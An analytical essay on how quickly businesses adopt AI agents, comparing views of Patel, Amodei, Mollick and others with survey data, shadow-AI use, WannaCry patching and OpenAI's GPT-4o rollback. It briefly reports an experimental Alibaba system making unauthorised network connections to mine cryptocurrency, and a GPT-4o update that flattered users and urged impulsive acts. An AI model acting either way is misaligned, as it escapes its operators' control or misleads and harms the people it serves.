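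Patel thinks people use slow diffusion as an excuse for what models can't do. Employers hire people all the time, even though hiring is difficult and the candidate may turn out to be bad at the job. An AI should be easier to take on. It can read a company's chats and files in minutes and share what other copies have learned, and once a firm has vetted one copy, the firm can hire as many as it likes. If firms still prefer people, Patel argues, people must be able to do something the models can't.

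Patel ran into this himself when he tried for years to get language models to help with his podcast, for instance by picking the best clips from a transcript. He says they do this about 70% as well as he would like, and that he can't coach them to improve as he could an employee, so he still hires people. His podcast has no compliance department and he is keen on AI, so most of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe don't apply. It is only one business, though, and he was describing the models of early 2026.

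Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence. He argues that skilled and enterprising immigrants can start contributing to an economy almost at once, without waiting for it to reorganise around them, and that an AI with all their abilities could do whatever they do to fit in. This is hard to dispute, but it implies little about how quickly firms will adopt an AI with only some of those abilities.

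Amodei takes a middle position and expects diffusion to be "extremely fast, but not instant". He says AI is spreading much faster than any earlier technology, but a large company still has to get Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through legal, security and compliance checks and set it up for everyone. Executives far from the technology must understand what it is for, then explain it to the managers below them. Start-ups therefore adopt a new product many months before, say, a large food company does.

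According to Amodei, many firms have found Claude Code so useful that they take shortcuts in procurement, and they have moved much faster than they did when Anthropic sold them plain access to its models. He doesn't attribute all the remaining delay to procedure, and told Patel that another obstacle to deployment was models' unreliability at operating a computer.

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, emphasises that much of a firm's working knowledge is unwritten. The manual may state that refunds over $500 need a manager's signature, while staff know that one customer always gets a refund and that the manager signs whatever Priya has already checked. New employees and AI systems both have trouble learning this. Mollick has also raised the possibility that an AI agent could learn to produce good results without anyone mapping how the firm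 gets them. In that case, disorganised firms might gain as much as well-organised ones.

Firms have adopted agents fastest in programming, but this doesn't settle the dispute. Amodei pointed out that Anthropic's customers seldom complain that Claude lacks experience of their code, because it can read all the code at the start of a task. Patel answered that programming is unusual because a codebase is a written memory of the job, which few other jobs have. Fast adoption in programming also fits Mollick's view, which predicts quick adoption where knowledge is written down, and Narayanan and Kapoor's, because programmers can often change their own tools without reorganising anyone else's work.

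### A new version or a new employee

All of these positions depend partly on whether a learning agent is more like a new version of software or a new employee. If it is like software, it has to go through testing, approval and scheduling, and the record of past upgrades is a reasonable guide to how quickly firms will adopt it. If it is like an employee, the firm can use something like its existing hiring process, which is quicker and doesn't require change-board approval, validation against written requirements or a rollback plan.

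Firms also let employees learn without retesting them after every lesson. A new claims handler has her work checked closely for a few months, then gets occasional spot checks and a higher spending limit. For an AI agent that learns, this approach is much more suitable than a single approval, and it costs less than repeating the full test every week. A firm that treated its agents as trainees could probably start using them sooner.

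The comparison is weaker in other ways. Suppose an insurer is choosing between 400 claims handlers and 400 copies of an AI agent.

*Background checks* are at first easier to run on the agent than on people. The insurer must check the identities, references and criminal records of 400 people, but it can vet one model and copy it. A person's record usually remains a fair guide to their character, but the supplier may replace the model and each copy may learn something different, so the insurer would have to vet the agent again from time to time. Nobody has decades of experience in judging an agent's references.

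Access rights are more awkward for Patel's argument. Part of the agent's advantage is that it can read all of a company's files in minutes, but few security officers would give a new employee access to all of them. A trainee typically sees only the claims she is handling. If the insurer restricts the agent in the same way, the agent loses much of that advantage. If it doesn't, somebody must approve unusually broad permissions, and getting that approval is the kind of delay Amodei describes.

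*Liability* for a wrongly refused claim falls on the insurer in most cases, whether a person or an agent made the decision. But a person, unlike an agent, has a reason to be careful, because she can lose her job and, in some professions, her licence. The insurer might try to recover its losses from the agent's supplier, but the contract may cap the amount. Where the law requires a doctor or an auditor to sign, that person has to check enough of the agent's work to be willing to do so.

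*Shared faults* are the biggest difference. Suppose any newcomer has a 1% chance of misreading a particular rule about flood damage.

| | 400 people | 400 identical agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average number who misread the rule | 4 | 4 |
| Chance that at least one does | 98% | 1% |
| Chance that all 400 do | Practically zero | 1% |

The average is the same, but the insurer can absorb four people's mistakes every year and might not survive a month in which every flood claim goes wrong. A supervisor is also more likely to notice the four people's mistake when their 396 colleagues do the work differently. But once somebody finds the agents' mistake, one correction can fix all 400, whereas the insurer has to find each of the four people. The insurer would be sensible to start with ten agents, so even an enthusiastic firm has a reason to roll them out in stages.

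Byrnes's immigrants also join any one firm a few at a time. If the insurer normally replaces a tenth of its 400 claims handlers each year, it has shown that it can train and supervise 40 newcomers a year, but not that it can take on 400 in a week. Hiring is good evidence that one capable newcomer can become useful within months, but weaker evidence about how fast a firm could hand over a whole department.

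### What the 2026 figures favour

The positions lead to different expectations about what would happen if suppliers began to sell agents that learn a job well.

| Position | What slows uptake now | What would follow from better learning |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Organisations, laws and habits | Use would still deepen over years |
| Patel and Byrnes | Missing abilities, above all learning on the job | Firms would take on agents about as readily as staff |
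| Amodei | Mostly approval and setup, plus some unreliability | Revenue would keep growing several-fold a year, with start-ups months ahead of large firms |
| Mollick | Unwritten knowledge | Agents would spread further into such work, if they could pick the knowledge up |

Amodei thinks that even after AI reaches the level of a "country of geniuses in a data center", trillions of dollars in revenue could take another year or two to follow. He allows that it could take five years but doubts it will. He also thinks AI companies could earn trillions even if their models can't learn on the job, which is his clearest disagreement with Patel.

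The best evidence that capability affects how fast businesses adopt AI is Amodei's comparison between Claude Code and plain access to Anthropic's models. The same kinds of companies bought both from Anthropic, and their lawyers and security teams presumably had similar questions about both, yet they adopted Claude Code, the more useful product, much faster. If the speed of adoption depended only on the organisations, they should have adopted both at a similar rate. Amodei has a commercial interest in this account, but Anthropic's revenue makes it believable.

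The Census figures point weakly in the same direction. In three-survey averages, which reduce noise, use rose from 17.4% at the end of November 2025 to 19.7% in mid-April 2026, and then to 24.1% in mid-September. The pace of growth therefore rose from about 6 percentage points a year to about 10. Some acceleration is normal early in the spread of a technology. In the standard S-shaped curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows at a constant rate. If that ratio had kept growing at its winter rate, use would have reached about 22.4% by September. The extra 1.7 points may be due to better models, but they may equally be due to suppliers adding AI to office software that firms already had.

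The accuracy of firms' forecasts is also evidence that their own procedures set the timing of adoption. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and about 9% were using it by the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The following winter, firms' answers implied that 22% would be using it six months later, and in late July 21.8% were. Firms that can predict their own adoption this well have probably already begun to choose, approve and pay for something. More recently, firms have adopted AI faster than they planned. Between December and early May, the share that expected to be using AI in six months was never above 23%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), but by 1 November 25% were using it.

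Firms' reasons for holding back are harder to interpret. The Brussels Times reports that high costs and a shortage of skills hindered wider use in the EU, and it doesn't list approval among the main obstacles. When the Census Bureau first asked American firms in detail, the most common reason they gave for not using AI was that it didn't apply to their business. A roofing company that gives this answer may be right that no model can do its work, which would support Patel. But its owner may never have considered using AI to write quotes, in which case the obstacle is habit.

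Upgrade lag is a poor predictor of AI use in health care. The industry was the furthest behind in Lansweeper's Windows 10 figures, yet in early October, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6% of all businesses, according to Kent Applied. The two groups don't match exactly, since Lansweeper's includes drug companies and the Census Bureau's includes child care. The likely explanation is that certification can tie an imaging workstation to an old version of Windows without stopping a receptionist from using a chatbot to draft letters. Nursing and residential care facilities, which are in the same sector, used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care.

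Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about depth of use have held up better so far. Models improved greatly between 2023 and early 2026, yet nine in ten executives still reported no effect on productivity or jobs. The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. These are modest changes for a technology that some of its makers expect to match Nobel Prize winners. The executives' forecasts may prove too low, as most forecasts of AI revenue did. But Patel would also have predicted little change up to now, because the models couldn't learn on the job.

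Amodei's account best fits both the fast-growing revenue and the persistent delays, but Patel and Byrnes's main prediction has not yet been tested. Once an agent that can learn a job the way a new employee does is on sale, the first place to test it will be small businesses with keen owners and few rules. If people like Patel stop hiring video editors within a few months while hospitals and insurers carry on as before, each side will have been right about a different kind of firm.

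## What slow business adoption would hold back, and what it would not

If small firms with keen owners adopt learning agents years before hospitals and insurers do, they will run into many of the agents' faults first. The supplier can then fix them, and a hospital can read about them before signing a contract. This is the best reason to think that slow adoption makes AI safer, and it doesn't depend on anyone planning it.

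### Early adopters find the faults

Suppose 1,000 insurers will eventually use the same claims agent, and it has a fault that makes it pay some claims twice. Someone discovers the fault 60 days after the agent's release. If the insurers adopt the agent at an even pace over three years (1,095 days), 60/1,095 of them, or 5.5%, are using it by then, which is about 55 insurers. If they all adopt it within a month of its release, all 1,000 are using it.

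That comparison overstates the benefit of slow adoption, because more users would probably notice the fault sooner. Suppose instead that users discover the fault after a fixed total amount of use. In the slow case, 55 insurers have used the agent for an average of 30 days each by day 60, a total of about 1,640 days of use. In the fast case, the insurers reach the same total on day 10, when a third of them have the agent.

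| What brings the fault to light | Exposed if adoption takes three years | Exposed if adoption takes one month |
|---|---|---|
| The passing of 60 days | 5.5% | 100% |
| About 1,640 days of use in total | 5.5% | 33% |

Slow adoption therefore cuts the share of exposed insurers by a factor of 6 to 18. The true share could be well below 5.5%, because adoption tends to start more slowly than an even pace, as it did with new versions of SQL Server. Using the agent would probably reveal double payments, but a mistake in the year-end accounts would not appear until the end of the year, however many insurers had the agent.

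Waiting protects late adopters only from faults that early adopters meet and report. A ten-person broker that adopts an AI agent early may never handle the kind of claim that the agent later gets wrong at a large insurer. An insurer whose agent has paid claims twice may also prefer to tell only the supplier, leaving other firms unaware of the fault.

Slow adoption would not hold back faults that arrive in later updates, because the supplier of a hosted agent can change it for every customer at once. If 1,000 insurers adopted the same agent at a steady rate over three years, a bad update halfway through could reach 500 of them on the same day.

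### Pooled learning may not need the slow firms

Slow adoption would also limit how much agents learn from one another, but only if the agents at late-adopting firms would have learned much that others could use. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, passes on Beren Millidge's suggestion that specialised agents might do jobs and then bring what they had learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would combine it in batches.

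Patel expects diminishing returns from adding more consulting agents. The first 1,000 would each learn a great deal, and the next 1,000 would learn less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything very important that the others had missed. He wouldn't be surprised if the gains followed a power law in the number of agents.

Patel uses this to argue that the first company with learning agents would not run away from its competitors, since a larger fleet would add little. The same reasoning weakens slow adoption as a brake, because a supplier could get much of the benefit from its first customers. If learning grows as the number of agents raised to the power a, then a share s of the full fleet yields

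share of the full gain = s^a

Nobody has measured a for agents that learn on the job, so the two values in the table are assumptions.

| Share of the fleet at work | Share of the full gain if a = 0.3 | Share of the full gain if a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 4% |
| 5% | 41% | 12% |
| 20% | 62% | 32% |
| 50% | 81% | 62% |

If firms adopt at an even pace over three years, a fifth of the fleet is in use after about seven months. At the lower exponent, the supplier already has most of the gain by then, and the slowest half of firms would add only 19% of the total gain. Slow adoption holds back a good deal of the gain at the higher exponent.

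The formula also leaves out time. A fifth of the fleet accumulates as many hours in five months as the whole fleet does in one. If learning depends on total hours of experience, slow adoption mainly delays it.

A more serious problem is that the formula treats all agents as interchangeable. In the same essay, Patel describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel argues that each lab prepares its slides differently and each job contains hundreds of such tasks, so an agent would have to learn them on the job, as people do.

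If he is right, the formula would apply separately to each kind of work, so a million consulting agents would teach the shared model little about pathology, and a job that no agent had done would contribute nothing. Hospitals that held back would keep much of their expertise out of the shared model, at least while suppliers don't train on business customers' data by default. But they wouldn't stop the model from learning to program, which is the work where firms have adopted agents fastest and the skill most useful for building better AI.

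### AI companies as their own customers

AI companies don't have to wait for an insurer's approval to use their own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and that their use is growing faster than other teams' at the company. OpenAI had also reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

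*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI in a day, more than the roughly $16,700 per developer in Amodei's example of a large customer.

So if AI speeds up AI research, models could improve quickly while most businesses are still testing last year's. It is less clear how much AI speeds up research. The agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running finished models. OpenAI doesn't expect research as a whole to accelerate as much as its individual measures do, because the work has many other bottlenecks. In December 2025, Patel doubted that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could work out how to build a human-like learner, and an intern that needs well-defined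 tasks doesn't settle whether they could.

Slow adoption can still hold AI companies back by reducing their revenue. Amodei told Patel that computing capacity has to be ordered a year or two ahead. If Anthropic ordered enough capacity for revenue to keep growing tenfold a year and it grew only fivefold, the company would go bankrupt, so it orders less. The effect has been small so far because revenue has grown rapidly even though most firms have changed little. It would be larger if growth came to depend on the firms that are slowest to buy.

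Slow adoption by other businesses also does little to protect against accidents inside AI companies. Several incidents in 2026 began in these companies' evaluations and internal work, including one in which an experimental system at Alibaba made unauthorised network connections and started mining cryptocurrency, according to the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre.

### Staff who don't wait for approval

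Employees can start using AI before their employer has approved any, and estimates of how many do so vary widely. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that almost one in ten British workers had used an AI tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports that 71% had used unapproved consumer tools.

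Much of the gap probably comes from the questions. If a firm has no policy on AI, an employee who opens a chatbot is using an unapproved tool but not a banned one. Other surveys fall in between:

- 27% of government professionals said they used unsanctioned tools, according to Butler (2026), in *Shadow AI in government*.
- Between a fifth and a third of workers at large organisations used AI outside the IT department's control, according to a Lenovo survey in Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*.
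- Half of workers used unapproved tools every month, according to Hale (2026), in *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever*.

Microsoft and Lenovo both sell technology that firms could approve instead, so they benefit if unapproved use looks common.

The security company Netskope monitors people's activity instead of surveying them. It found that 47% of people who used generative AI at work did so through personal accounts, down from 78% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share using employer-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%. TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026) dates Netskope's records to between October 2024 and October 2025.

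Firms seem to be getting personal accounts under control, as the share of users who have them fell from 78% to 47% in a year. But the number of users at the average organisation tripled over the same year, so for every 78 users with personal accounts at the start, there were 141 at the end. Use outside the firm's control therefore grew by about 80%. Other firms may have more of it, because Netskope's customers have paid for a product that monitors such use.

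Blocking has helped limit the number of AI apps that organisations use. Nine in ten of the organisations Netskope monitors block at least some AI apps, and the average organisation went from using six to eight while the number of available apps that Netskope tracks grew fivefold. But an employee with a phone can get around a block. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects unapproved use to persist because staff adopt new services faster than organisations can assess them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*.

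Unapproved use can also give suppliers training data from firms that are slow to adopt AI. James Longster, a technology lawyer quoted in the Claims Journal article, said that an unauthorised tool is nearly always a consumer version that uses people's data for training, though some users opt out. A bank might spend a year negotiating a contract that forbids training on its data while its analysts paste the same data into their personal accounts.

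A firm's procedures still hold back the riskier uses. A claims handler's personal chatbot can read whatever she pastes into it, but it can't pay a claim or log in to the insurer's database. An agent that does her whole job needs that access, which she usually can't grant on her own. Unapproved use therefore spreads help with writing and analysis much faster than it spreads agents that act on a firm's systems.

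### WannaCry and the cost of late repairs

Delaying an upgrade helps a firm avoid faults in the new version, but it is harmful when that version fixes a fault in the old one. If firms install a fix at an even pace over three years, only 5.5% of them have it after 60 days.

On 12 May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, spread to more than 200,000 machines in at least 100 countries. Microsoft had released a patch 59 days earlier that would have stopped it. A hospital that always waited 60 days to install patches, so that others could find any faults first, would have installed this one the day after the attack.

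The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that the WannaCry attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for England's public health service, the NHS. Staff at 34 of them were locked out of their devices. The other 46 were not infected but still had trouble, often because they had shut down their own email and other systems as a precaution. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The NHS counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the full number at about 19,500. At least 139 people had an urgent appointment for suspected cancer cancelled.

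NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national IT systems, sent the trusts alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking them to install the patch. But the health department had no formal way to check whether they had done so. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so they needed a patch, not a version upgrade. Windows XP, which no longer got patches, ran on about 5% of NHS devices and accounted for a minority of the infections. Some of the XP devices were scanners whose manufacturers managed the software. Hospital staff couldn't update these scanners but could have disconnected them from the network.

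The delay was not unusual. At the average pace Kotzias and colleagues measured for desktop programs, about 54% of vulnerable machines would still lack a patch after 59 days. The National Audit Office also found that properly managed firewalls would have protected even unpatched trusts, so slow patching was not the only cause of the damage.

A business that runs an AI model on its own servers could face the same problem. If researchers found a way to make the model reveal customers' records, its developer could publish a corrected version the same day, but each business would have to install it. The businesses that took longest to test the original model might also take longest to test the correction.

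### How OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update

A supplier can fix a hosted model for everyone much faster. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT overly agreeable. Its replies flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the rollback was complete for free users and would follow for paying users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. None of ChatGPT's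 users, who numbered about 500 million, had to install anything.

The whole episode took less than a week, whereas many NHS computers still lacked Microsoft's patch more than eight weeks after its release. OpenAI could withdraw the update quickly because it controlled which version people used, but that control had also allowed it to send the update to everyone within two days. Restoring the old version could not undo any decisions people had made on the model's advice over the weekend.

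OpenAI first tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. Testing on an early group can protect everyone else only if somebody measures the right thing, and here the model's increased flattery improved its scores.

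OpenAI promised afterwards to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a release, and to add an optional early-testing phase in some cases. Neither change would let a business choose how long to delay an update. If ChatGPT had let firms stay a week behind, their staff would never have used the faulty version, but OpenAI would have needed a separate way to send them urgent fixes.
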